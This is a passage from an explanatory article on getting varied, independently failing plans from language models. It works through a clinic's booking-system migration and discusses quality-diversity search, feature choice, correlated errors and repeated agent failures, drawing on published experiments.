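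| Stage | Total attempts | Filled cells | Attempts per newly filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 8,000 | 1,132 | 7 |
| After two rounds | 24,000 | 1,744 | 26 |
| After four rounds | 40,000 | 2,125 | 42 |
| After eight rounds | 72,000 | 2,708 | 55 |

The search raised the average number of filled cells per question from 1.1 to 2.7, but each new cell took more effort to find than the last.

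Moussa and colleagues also drew 72,000 plain samples for the same questions. They took 1,500 correct queries from each method and used a program that looks at a query's structure to compare pairs that answered the same question. The two queries used different strategies in 66.2% of pairs from the search and 45.5% of pairs from plain sampling. They did not count how many cells the plain samples would fill.

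This is good evidence that a search can produce a wider variety of approaches than plain sampling with the same number of attempts. But some of the difference may come from sorting, since a grid keeps at most one query per cell. An engineer could get part of the benefit by sorting plain samples into the same grid. The search also used more tokens, because its prompts included a target approach and usually an earlier query.

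Counting cells can also overstate how many different strategies the search found. Any two queries it kept for the same question came from different cells, but a third of those pairs used the same strategy, according to the separate program.

Moussa and colleagues then mixed each set of queries into a model's further training. The model trained with the search's queries found an average of 9.1 correct strategies per question in 128 attempts, compared with 7.4 for the model trained with plain samples. But it solved no more questions (74.8% compared with 75.6%), so the additional strategies were mostly for questions that the other model could also solve.

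### When one model supplies every idea

A language model can keep making the same kinds of change even when instructed to produce something new in every round. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 10,000 edits from 121 runs of four systems. The most common edit was adjusting a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

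Searches also tend to stay close to the solution they start from. When Lange and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve good solutions to ten programming contests, it improved them by about 2.3% on average, mostly with changes that stayed close to the originals. A search that starts with the clinic's overnight switch may use most of its requests to make small improvements to that plan.

A model can also fill a new cell without a new idea. Röpke and colleagues evolve school mathematics problems, using story settings as cells. In one example, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across. To fill the "Scientific" cell, the model moved the fog to an experimental field and changed miles to kilometres, which left the answer at 2,048 minutes. This suits their purpose, because they want the same reasoning in different settings, and they filter out close paraphrases. But in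 the clinic's grid, replacing "staff" with "contractor" in plan A would fill a cell just as easily.

Donaghy and Rastogi tested a search in which several models supply the changes. Their programs compete in Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer memory and try to crash each other. The descriptor's two features are the share of memory that a program touches and the program's length multiplied by how long it survives. In each round, the model wrote a new program 10% of the time and changed an existing one 90% of the time. The best program of each round became an opponent in later rounds.

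They compared three arrangements with almost the same total number of requests:

- one search using a single model, with 250 requests per round
- four connected searches using the same model, with 62 requests each
- four connected searches using GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also with 62 requests each

The connected searches sent each other their best programs. At the end, the researchers merged the four archives and kept the best program in each cell.

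| Arrangement | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.5 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.9 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.9 |

Splitting the work among copies of one model filled no more cells than a single search, but splitting it among four different models filled many more. The mixed group also needed about 27% fewer requests per filled cell than four copies did. Programs received from a different model landed in an empty cell 42% to 48% of the time. Programs received from a copy of the same model did so 9% to 14% of the time for three of the models and 35% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

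The other results are less certain. According to the caption of the QD-score chart, the four copies scored highest in the final round, which contradicts the table. When Donaghy and Rastogi tested the best programs against programs written by people, all four models did best in the mixed group, but results varied so much between runs that several of the differences could be due to chance. They give one coverage figure for the single search rather than one per model, so the best of the four models might fill more than 63% on its own. The study also covers only one game.

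Even so, the cell counts help interpret an empty cell. *HMACE* (2026) reports that coverage stopped growing early on two optimisation tasks, and suggests that good solutions to those tasks fall within a narrow range. In Core War, other models found workable programs for many of the cells that one model left empty, using the same total number of requests. An empty cell in the clinic's grid may therefore mean that no such plan works, or only that this model doesn't produce one.

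### Running a search for the clinic

With only nine cells, the manager doesn't need an evolutionary search. It is cheaper to describe each cell in a sentence and ask for nine plans, as in the method of listing approaches first. A search becomes worthwhile when the grid has too many cells to request one by one, or when plans get much better through repeated revision. It could then work like this:

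1. Start with plans for several listed approaches, not just the model's usual plan.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and ask for a new version of its plan that belongs in a particular empty cell. Once in every ten requests, ask for a plan from scratch.
3. In a new conversation, have a judge classify and score the plan without seeing the target cell.
4. Keep the plan if its cell is empty or its score is higher than the occupant's. Record the discarded plans too, in case the judge was wrong.
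5. Stop when 20 requests in a row have filled no new cell.
6. Spend the same number of tokens on plain samples, have the judge sort them into the same grid, and compare the filled cells.

If a second model is available, it can write every other variation. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes AlphaEvolve as a service with the models, program database and prompt selection built in. But AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scoring, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. The clinic's scores would only be a judge's opinion of untried plans.

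The grid also can't show differences that its descriptor leaves out. For example, all three overnight plans and all three staged plans could load the same exported file without checking it, so six of the nine plans in a full grid could fail together.

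## Choosing the features on which plans must differ

The clinic's first grid sorted plans by how the clinic switches and who does the work. The manager could easily choose even worse features, such as tone (formal, neutral or friendly) and length (half a page, two pages or ten). Nine versions of the overnight switch could then fill every cell. Coverage would be 100%, but all nine plans would fail if one file were incomplete.

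Now suppose the features are how far a plan relies on the exported file and how easily staff can return to the old system. These plans could fill the grid:

| | No way back | Back within a day | Back at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the file unchecked | Plan A, the overnight switch | Plan A, with the old system ready to restart | Both systems run, but nobody compares them |
| Checks the file | Overnight switch after counting the bookings | The same, with the old system ready to restart | Plan C, with its nightly comparison |
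| Doesn't use the file | Staff retype all future bookings over a weekend | The same, with the old system ready to restart | New bookings go into the new system, and the old one runs until its last appointment |

The six plans in the lower two rows would catch the missing bookings or avoid the problem. Plan B belongs in the top row with plan A, although its approach is different.

### A robot that loses a leg

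Experiments with robots show how much a good choice of features can help. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large store of gaits and then damaged the robot. Each gait had 36 settings, such as how far and when each joint moves. The descriptor was the share of time that each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites tried 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and kept the fastest it found for each cell. This took about two weeks on one computer and filled about 13,000 cells.

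When the real robot slows down, it looks for a gait that still works. It tests a promising gait for a few seconds, measures its speed, and corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones. After the first test, the correction is approximately

$$\text{new}(x)=\text{old}(x)+k(x,y)\,\big(\text{measured}(y)-\text{old}(y)\big),$$

where y is the tested gait, x is any gait in the store, and k falls from 1 towards 0 as their descriptors move apart. Suppose the robot expects 0.30 metres per second and manages only 0.05. It lowers its prediction for the tested gait by 0.25. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, it lowers the prediction by about 0.19 for a gait in which one leg spends a quarter less of the time on the ground. If the tested gait always kept a certain leg on the ground, the prediction for an otherwise similar gait that never uses that leg falls by only 0.02. A few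 failures with a broken leg therefore steer the robot towards gaits that don't need it.

The robot stops searching once a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. In the four damaged conditions below, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight tests.

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait the robot found (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
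| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Most of the benefit came from the store. In simulations with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 tests. Testing random gaits from the store and keeping the best reached 0.21. Searching the 36 settings without the store reached only 0.04.

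The descriptor suited this damage because it had separate cells for gaits that barely use a particular leg. Such a gait may be slower than the best one on an undamaged robot, so a search for speed alone would discard it. When the middle left leg was missing, many of the gaits that were still fast were among those that used that leg least.

The same descriptor would help little with a weak battery, which could slow every stored gait. In simulations with a missing leg, recovery got worse on slopes of more than 10 degrees. Cully and colleagues attribute this to the simple controller, which couldn't keep the legs vertical on a slope, so a finer grid of the same gaits probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

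A second experiment shows how a descriptor can fail. Cully and colleagues gave a robotic arm with eight joints the task of dropping a ball into a bin, and tested it with 14 kinds of joint damage. The descriptor was the gripper's final position, so the store kept only one set of joint angles for each position and discarded any others. The arm reached the bin in every run under 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs under the other two. In those cases, the store did not contain the movements that would have worked. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the descriptor.

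### How exact the choice must be

Another result from the same study suggests that the exact features matter less, and Cully and colleagues conclude that the choice isn't critical. They built stores for the walking robot with ten other descriptors, including how the body tilts and how much energy each leg uses, and with random sets of six features drawn from a pool of 63. After 17 tests on a simulated robot with a missing leg, the median speed was 0.24 metres per second with the original descriptor, 0.20 to 0.24 with the ten others, and 0.23 with the random sets.

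The medians do not show the worst outcomes. In the slowest 5% of recoveries, the robot walked at 0.19 metres per second or less with the original descriptor, 0.14 or less with random features, and 0.08 or less with the worst of the alternatives. The pool of 63 features was also favourable, because every feature measured some aspect of how the robot moves. A gait that tilts the body differently probably uses the legs differently too. None was as irrelevant to walking as a plan's tone is to moving a clinic's bookings.

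So for the clinic, a feature has to vary with something the fault affects, but it doesn't have to name the fault. Sorting plans by how long the old system stays on would probably reveal plan C, even if the manager never thought about missing bookings.

### Switching to a different way of planning

A language-model agent can use a store of alternatives much as the damaged robot does. In *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 direct an agent that finds objects in a simulated house and carries them to a destination. Their search evolved the instructions that tell the model how to plan, and sorted them by the share of the agent's actions that gather information and by how consistently its actions advance the task instead of repeating or undoing earlier ones.

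If the agent makes no progress for ten steps, the program returns the house to the last saved state and switches to the instructions whose descriptor is furthest from that of the current instructions. The success score was 0.31 without switching, 0.41 when the program chose the replacement ignoring descriptors, and 0.47 with the full method. In a separate navigation test of 1,839 episodes, adding a similar store raised success only from 35.2% to 37.3%.

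The features suit the kind of failure that Xu and colleagues had in mind. An agent that keeps wandering through distant rooms can benefit from instructions to collect nearby objects first. But if the door to the destination were locked, changing the agent's style would probably not help.

The method also relies on undoing failed attempts, which a simulator can do by returning the house to a saved state. The clinic can't rerun Monday morning if a plan fails, so the manager needs to know before the switch how easily staff could reverse each plan.

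### Searching for situations that cause failure

A quality-diversity search can look for faults instead of plans. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that helps a person pick up a bottle. The person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which bottle they want and moves towards it. The search varied the positions of the bottles and the errors in the person's steering, and a scenario scored higher the longer the robot took, up to ten seconds. The descriptor had two parts, the distance between the bottles and how far the steering strayed from a straight path.

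With two bottles and 10,000 simulated scenarios, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells, random sampling filled 48%, and an optimiser that searched only for the worst failures filled 39%. When the researchers replaced steering error with an estimate of how rationally the person acts, MAP-Elites still filled 63%, but random sampling filled only 22% and the optimiser 25%. Random sampling did badly because a single stray movement makes a person look irrational, and most random paths contain at least one. Sampling the inputs evenly therefore didn't spread the scenarios evenly across the features.

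Some of the failures were predictable, such as when a person steers badly and leads the robot to the wrong bottle. But the robot also failed with nearly perfect steering when one bottle stood directly behind the other. As it passed the front bottle, it overestimated the probability that this was the target and stopped. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the fault to a rule that lowers the estimated cost of a target once the robot is near it, and the fault disappeared when they removed the rule. Using a real robot and joystick, they also reproduced failures that the search had found.

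The features did not include whether the bottles were lined up. The search found the problem because the grid had cells for accurate steering, and the search kept looking for slow scenarios in those cells too. A search for the worst failure overall could have spent all its effort on people who steer badly.

*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a different failure, in which the robot guesses correctly but the arrangement of objects pushes its joints towards their limits, so it has to plan again. The paper uses a neural network to predict how each scenario will end, then checks promising ones in the simulator, which reduces the number of slow simulations.

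The clinic could search for faults by asking a model for situations that differ in which part breaks and how long the problem stays hidden. The manager could then test the plans against these situations.

### Planners that forbid what they have already found

Automated planning has its own methods for producing a varied set of plans. A top-k planner returns the k best plans, which may be nearly identical. A diverse planner tries to avoid this, often by finding a plan, forbidding it along with every reordering of its steps, and searching again. A second program then selects the plans that differ most from one another.

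This selection is only as good as the distance measure. Suppose the clinic's staff can email the patients and print a backup list in either order. Both plans contain the same actions, so a distance based on actions is 0. Each plan passes through three states (nothing done, one step done, both done), but the middle state differs. The plans therefore share two of four distinct states, which makes their state distance 0.5, even though the order makes no difference.

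Suppose one plan compares the number of bookings before turning off the old system, and another does so afterwards. The measures again give 0 and 0.5, although this time the order determines whether staff find the missing bookings while the old system is still running. Neither measure distinguishes an important reordering from a trivial one.

In the rover example, Abdelwahed and colleagues call each combination of the user's features a behaviour, such as "soil first, two rovers". After finding a plan, their planner forbids its behaviour, which rules out every other plan with the same combination. They call this behaviour planning. The planner works by translating the task into a logical formula:

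$$\varphi'_n=\varphi_n\wedge F\wedge\bigwedge_{b\in S}\neg b.$$

The formula $\varphi_n$ is satisfiable exactly when a plan with n steps reaches the goal. F defines the features, and S contains the behaviours found so far, so each ¬b forbids one of them. A general-purpose solver looks for a solution, which gives the next plan. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no plan of that length has a new behaviour. A language model can't give this guarantee. It can follow an instruction to avoid earlier behaviours, but when it stops producing new ones, others may still exist.

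Abdelwahed and colleagues compared their planner with one that forbids individual plans and their reorderings. They used 1,450 tasks from 41 domains and three features: a plan's length, the number of resources it uses, and the order in which it reaches its goals. The table shows results for plans of the shortest possible length. The last column covers only tasks both planners solved, and uses the first plans the comparison planner returned.

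| Plans requested per task | Tasks solved: forbidding behaviours / forbidding plans | Total behaviours found: forbidding behaviours / forbidding plans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213 / 587 | 812 / 614 |
| 100 | 156 / 272 | 6,395 / 3,596 |
| 1,000 | 114 / 74 | 41,029 / 8,750 |

Forbidding behaviours found more varied plans but usually solved fewer tasks. When the researchers asked for five plans, each at most twice as long as the shortest plan, it solved 65 tasks, compared with 631. Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute the lower totals to the simple way they translated tasks into formulas.

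The planner also had an advantage in this comparison because it searches for different behaviours, which is what the score counts. It still led when the other method selected its final plans by the same count, with 812 behaviours to 653 for five plans per task. The experiment did not test whether a plan with a different behaviour still works when something goes wrong.

A clinic plan written in ordinary language has no formal definition that a solver could use. A later version of the planner accepts a simulator instead. In *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026), Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues use it to propose land-use plans for the town of St Andrews. The features are scores for sustainability and for the mix of land uses. A simulated appointment system could be used in the same way for the clinic, but someone would have to build it and decide which faults to include.

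### Who should choose the features

The obvious way to choose the features is to ask an expert. In the case studies, the researchers acted as the experts and chose different features for each purpose. For plots of the Aladdin story, the feature was who marries whom, and for a level of Super Mario, it was whether the player kills or avoids an enemy. An expert can explain why a feature matters but may have little experience of rare faults.

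Past incidents can supply some of those faults. If another clinic lost its repeat appointments, a useful feature could be broader than that one error, such as whether the plan compares the two systems before the old one closes. That would also separate plans that catch duplicated or misdated bookings from plans that miss them. But incident reports mostly cover past ways of moving data, and a new kind of system can fail in new ways.

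A program can also learn the features. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for environments in which robot-control models fail. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The search varied 25 quantities, such as the positions of objects, the camera and the light. The descriptor was the model's internal activity, recorded at the start of each attempt and compressed to two numbers.

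They then trained each model on its own successful attempts in the difficult environments. For one of the three models, average success across four sets of tests rose from 61% to 79%. Training on environments from random variation gave 70%, and training on environments from a search for failures alone gave 65%. For another model, environments from the search for failures alone gave 79%, close to the 81% from the difficult environments.

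The two numbers kept only about half of the variation in the models' activity, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the compression may discard information that matters for the task. If two situations produce the same activity, a learned feature also puts them in the same cell, even if only one is dangerous. Learned features are harder to explain to a manager than a feature like "reliance on the exported file".

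The easiest way to choose the features is to ask a language model. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) asked GPT-4o for four moments in a robot's movement, such as its first contact with a mug, and four things to measure, such as the position of the gripper. Pairing each moment with each measurement gave 16 descriptors, each with its own grid. A new movement competed for a place in every grid, so a movement that looked ordinary on one descriptor could still be kept because of another.

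They compared this with two searches that each used a single descriptor, one written by an expert and one chosen by the model. To measure variety, they sorted the successful movements from all three by the expert's descriptor and counted the distinct ones.

| Task | Many descriptors from the model | One from the model | One from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 376 | 141 | 6 |
| Open a drawer | 334 | 97 | 113 |
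| Turn on a tap | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Slide a mug | 141 | 138 | 110 |

The expert's descriptor did badly partly because it gave the search little help early on. In the mug task, it recorded where the gripper first touched the mug, so it gave no information about movements that missed. Garrabé and colleagues expect the expert's descriptor to overtake the model's descriptors on this measure in longer runs. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 180 for the 376 grasps.

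Several small grids are still a good idea for the clinic. Six features with three values each would make 729 cells in a single grid, but three grids of two features each would have only 27 cells in total. The manager could fill one grid with features from staff, another with features from incident reports, and a third with features from a model.

### Failures nobody foresaw

Choosing features in advance seems to protect only against failures that someone has already imagined. Asking a model for the features may not help. A model that never writes a plan that checks for missing bookings may also fail to suggest reliance on the exported file as a feature. The 16 robot descriptors were successful, but the researchers had given GPT-4o a list of the available measurements, so the result doesn't show whether a model could suggest the right features without one.

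The walking robot provides a partial answer, because Cully and colleagues built its store of gaits without simulating damage or listing ways a leg could break. The descriptor recorded what each gait relied on, which was enough to handle a shortened, unpowered or missing leg. The clinic's manager can also list what each plan relies on, such as a file, a supplier, a licence or a particular employee. A plan that doesn't use the exported file is unaffected if the file has missing appointments or wrong dates, or won't open, even if nobody predicted these faults.

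Ease of reversal requires even less foresight. If the old system is still running and up to date, staff can return to it for almost any reason, including a problem nobody has diagnosed yet. How soon staff would notice a problem is also a useful feature, because they can't return to the old system if it is gone by the time they notice.

Features can also change as evidence comes in. Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend starting with an initial set, studying the failures that the search finds, and turning them into new features. In their case, the next feature would measure how closely the bottles line up. This approach works best where failures do little harm, as in a simulator, so the clinic could start by exporting a copy of one department's bookings and comparing it with the original.

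A model may leave the same thing out of both its plans and its features, and this risk is harder to remove. The manager can reduce it by giving the model a finished plan and asking what must be true for each step to work, rather than asking for important features. Since plan A includes the step "load the exported file", the model is then more likely to mention that the file must be complete. A receptionist or a second model, for example, could also answer the same question independently. No experiment directly supports either method for plans like the clinic's.

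Even in the clinic's better grid, all nine plans need a working computer network on Monday morning. A plan that also prints the week's appointments would land in the same cell as one that doesn't, so the printing wouldn't be a reason to keep it.

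## Testing whether the plans fail together

If every plan in a set needs a working network, that single shared weakness can matter more than the number of plans.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each plan fails 10% of the time. In 4% of cases, the reason is a cause that defeats every plan, such as a network failure. The other failures come from each plan's own faults, which occur independently. When the shared cause is absent, each plan therefore fails with probability 0.06/0.96, or 6.25%, and the chance that all n plans fail is

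$$0.04+0.96\times 0.0625^{\,n}.$$

| Number of plans | All fail, with the shared cause | All fail, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 1% |
| 3 | 4.02% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4.00% | one in ten billion |

Extra plans cannot bring the risk below 4%. The second plan removes 94% of the risk above that level, so the other eight reduce the risk very little.

A plan that avoids the shared cause adds much more protection. If it also fails 10% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, it and the original plan both fail only 1% of the time. Ten plans that share the cause all fail together four times as often. A manager who knows only that each plan works 90% of the time can't tell which kind of set the clinic has.

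### How many independent answers a set is worth

When people average several answers, the result depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. The correlation, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each of n answers has error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

The average of m independent answers has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent draws:

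$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

When the correlation ρ between answers is 0.5, ten answers carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones. No matter how many answers someone collects, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this correlation for 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Each model answered each question about 350 times. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer of 100,000 has an error of 2 if the true value is 1,000.

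| Source of the answers | Correlation between two errors | Effective number for 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |

Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the model's errors on each question had been equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

On any one question, the answers scattered independently around the model's usual answer, which was often far from the truth. If the truth is 1,000 and the answers scatter around 100,000, averaging 30 of them reduces the scatter, but the result is still close to 100,000.

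Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried to reduce the shared error. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 spread the answers more than four times as widely, but changed the accuracy of the averages by about 1% at most. Letting copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own removed 93% of the disagreement but left the shared error unchanged. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's answers separately, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested clearly beat the most accurate model's own average.

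The models answered without extended reasoning, and none was a leading model. The correlation also depends on the questions, and was 0.733 on a small set that asked how many objects fit in a container. The 0.906 figure therefore can't be applied directly to clinic plans, but it shows that many answers can contain very little independent information.

The effective number describes averages, and underestimates the chance that every plan fails. In the earlier example, the correlation between two plans' failures is (0.04375 − 0.1²)/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.375, so ten plans have an effective number of 2.3. If failures were independent, 2.3 plans would all fail about 0.5% of the time, but the ten plans all fail 4% of the time.

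### The same mistake again

Models can also repeat a specific mistake. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked six models that accept images to follow a spiral line and list the eight coloured dots on it in order. They gave each model every image three times. Eight dots can appear in 40,320 different orders, yet when two of a model's runs both got an image wrong, they gave the same wrong order 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

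On a spiral, it is especially easy to jump to the neighbouring turn of the line by mistake. This jump caused most of the errors on the most tightly wound spirals for five of the six models. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its accuracy on those spirals by 55.5 percentage points, although most of the other models gained little. Changing how a model works through a problem can therefore remove a mistake that it would repeat if asked again.

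Repeated mistakes can mislead anyone who trusts an answer because a model keeps giving it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three OpenAI models, using prompts they wrote themselves. On one of the tests, a set of difficult four-option science questions called GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried it, though usually only two or three participants tried each question.

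Some of these mistakes also appeared in models from another company. When GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison covered only 12 to 15 questions, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few of them.

Answers with more agreement were still more often right in every test, although the link was weak. Stopping once the answers agreed cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing the error rate. So if 45 of the clinic's 50 plans recommend an overnight switch, the manager can stop sampling, but has learned little about whether the switch is safe.

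### Repeated runs of agents

Agents carry out a series of steps, so their failures are closer to those of plans. Three recent experiments ran the same agent several times on each task:

- Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and reset all records between attempts.
- *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used 150 tasks. The agent solved 77 of them in all eight runs and 28 in none.
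- *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) used about 3,000 tasks that involve scientific software.

The last column of the table gives the share of tasks the agent would have solved at least once if every task had been equally hard and the attempts had been independent.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once | Expected if independent |
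|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | over 99.99% |
| The 150 tasks | 8 | 68% | 81% | 99.99% |
| Scientific software, Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 22.8% | 27.9% | about 41% |

The 41% takes into account that the second and third attempts succeeded less often than the first. In all three experiments, much of the gap is because some tasks are harder than others. Knowing this doesn't help someone who has only one task. Qwen3.8-27B failed about 54 of the business tasks 20 times in a row, and another attempt at those tasks would probably have failed too.

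Some kinds of failure repeat more than others. In *CausalDS* (2026), agents attempted each data-science problem three times. If an agent made a data-science error on a problem in one run, it made one in all three runs 52% of the time. The figure was 36% for reasoning errors and 8% for tool errors, such as crashes. Running an agent again is therefore more likely to fix a crash than a mistaken analysis.

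*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent consistently took a wrong path on tasks it always failed. On tasks it sometimes solved, it could follow the right path but drifted away from it in some runs. More attempts help with drift, but an agent that consistently takes a wrong path needs a different approach.

A failure can also recur in a particular situation. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent had to find lights and stands for a simulated job. In all three rounds of testing, it stopped looking for lights in one scenario and improvised stands in another. Improvised stands had also caused 14 of its 16 audited failures in an earlier simulator with different code, so the tendency to improvise them probably came from the agent.

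### Averaging and searching

Averaging uses every answer, so an error they all share remains in the result. But searching needs only one good plan and an evaluator that can recognise it. Bad plans waste time and money, but do no other harm if the evaluator rejects them.

Repeated sampling can help even when voting among the samples does not. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and usually makes the same mistake when it fails, a vote among 100 attempts will almost certainly choose that mistake. But there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the attempts is correct, and a reliable evaluator would find it.

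*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between success in one attempt and in k attempts as a sign of solutions that an agent can produce, but not consistently. On the business tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 52% with one attempt to 89% with k attempts, and the agent succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 11% of the tasks. A user who accepts the first result therefore often gets a failure.

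Li and colleagues used a program to compare the final records with the required ones. Many failed attempts had ended normally after making valid changes, so the lack of an error message was poor evidence of success.

An imperfect evaluator reduces the benefit of searching. Suppose 5% of plans are good, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Out of every 100 plans, it accepts 4.5 good ones and 9.5 bad ones on average, so an accepted plan has a 32% chance of being good. Sampling more plans makes it more likely that at least one is good, but doesn't raise the chance that an accepted plan is good.

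A shared blind spot is worse. If the evaluator doesn't account for missing bookings, it accepts plans that check for them as readily as plans that don't. An accepted plan is no more likely to include the check than one chosen at random from all the plans. Drexler's scheme carries this risk if the same model writes and criticises the plans.

The clinic has to do its search on paper or in a rehearsal because it can't start again with clean records after each failure, as the business agents could.

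### A table of plans and causes

The manager can do this with a table that has a row for each possible cause of failure and a column for each plan:

1. Collect causes from outside the model, such as incident reports from other clinics, the receptionists and the software supplier. Do this before reading any of the plans.
2. Describe each cause precisely, and decide what counts as failure. For the clinic, a plan fails if patients arrive on Monday and staff can't find their bookings.
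3. Test every plan against every cause. For faults in the data, rehearse with a damaged copy of the exported file. For other causes, have two people separately work through the plan's steps without knowing which method produced it.
4. Count the causes that defeat every plan.
5. Repeat the test with the same number of plain samples.

The causes of failure need to come from outside the model because, as with features, a model may overlook the same fault again. The test also favors a search if the manager has already used those causes to choose its features. For example, a grid built around how much plans rely on the exported file will naturally do well when the file is incomplete. Some causes should therefore stay hidden from whoever writes the prompts and features.

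Suppose the manager has five plans from a list of approaches. They are plans A, B and C, a version of plan A that counts the bookings before turning off the old system, and a plan in which staff spend the weekend retyping all future bookings from the old system.

| Cause | A | A with a count | B | C | Retyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export leaves out repeat appointments | fails | works | fails | works | works |
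| Export puts some bookings on the wrong day | fails | fails | fails | works | works |
| New system freezes when everyone logs in | fails | fails | works | works | fails |
| Old system's licence ends on Friday night | works | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Network is down on Monday morning | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Only the network failure makes all five plans fail. Five plain samples might instead contain four versions of plan A and one of plan B. Missing bookings, wrong dates or a network failure would each make that whole set fail, so it has three shared causes of failure instead of one.

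One set of five could be unusually lucky or unlucky. If the manager tests a larger pool of M plans, and cause j defeats $f_j$ of them, the average number of causes that would defeat a random set of n plans is

$$\sum_j \frac{\binom{f_j}{n}}{\binom{M}{n}}.$$

Each term is the chance that all n plans drawn are ones the cause would defeat. Suppose 20 plain samples contain 17 versions of plan A, two of plan B and one of plan C. If five are drawn at random, the terms are 0.75 for missing bookings, 0.75 for wrong dates, 0.40 for the freeze, 0 for the licence and 1 for the network. The total is 2.9, so the first set of plain samples was typical.

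Some causes are more likely than others. If the manager can estimate the probability of each cause, adding up the probabilities of the ones that defeat every plan gives a rough version of the 4% in the opening example. This works as long as the causes rarely occur together.

The table also shows which plans are worth keeping. Plans A and C together cover every situation except the network failure, as do all five plans together. Plan A with a count works in every situation where plan A does, and also when bookings are missing, so it can replace plan A.

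The clinic can still carry out only one plan. A backup helps if the manager discovers the problem before the switch, or if staff can change plans afterwards. The licence is easy to check because the supplier can confirm its end date in advance. If it runs for another month, plan C fails only when the network is down, and printing the week's appointments would cover that. The exercise's best result might therefore be an improved plan C.

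### What researchers have tested this way

The closest published tests use computer programs, with test inputs in place of the clinic's causes. They build on an old method for making software more reliable, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the majority's output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that versions by 27 programmers failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

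In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI agents. They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same error. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many used the circle that passes through all three points, even though a smaller circle can sometimes enclose them. A few other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Asking the clinic's model how to load the exported file could mislead every plan in the same way.

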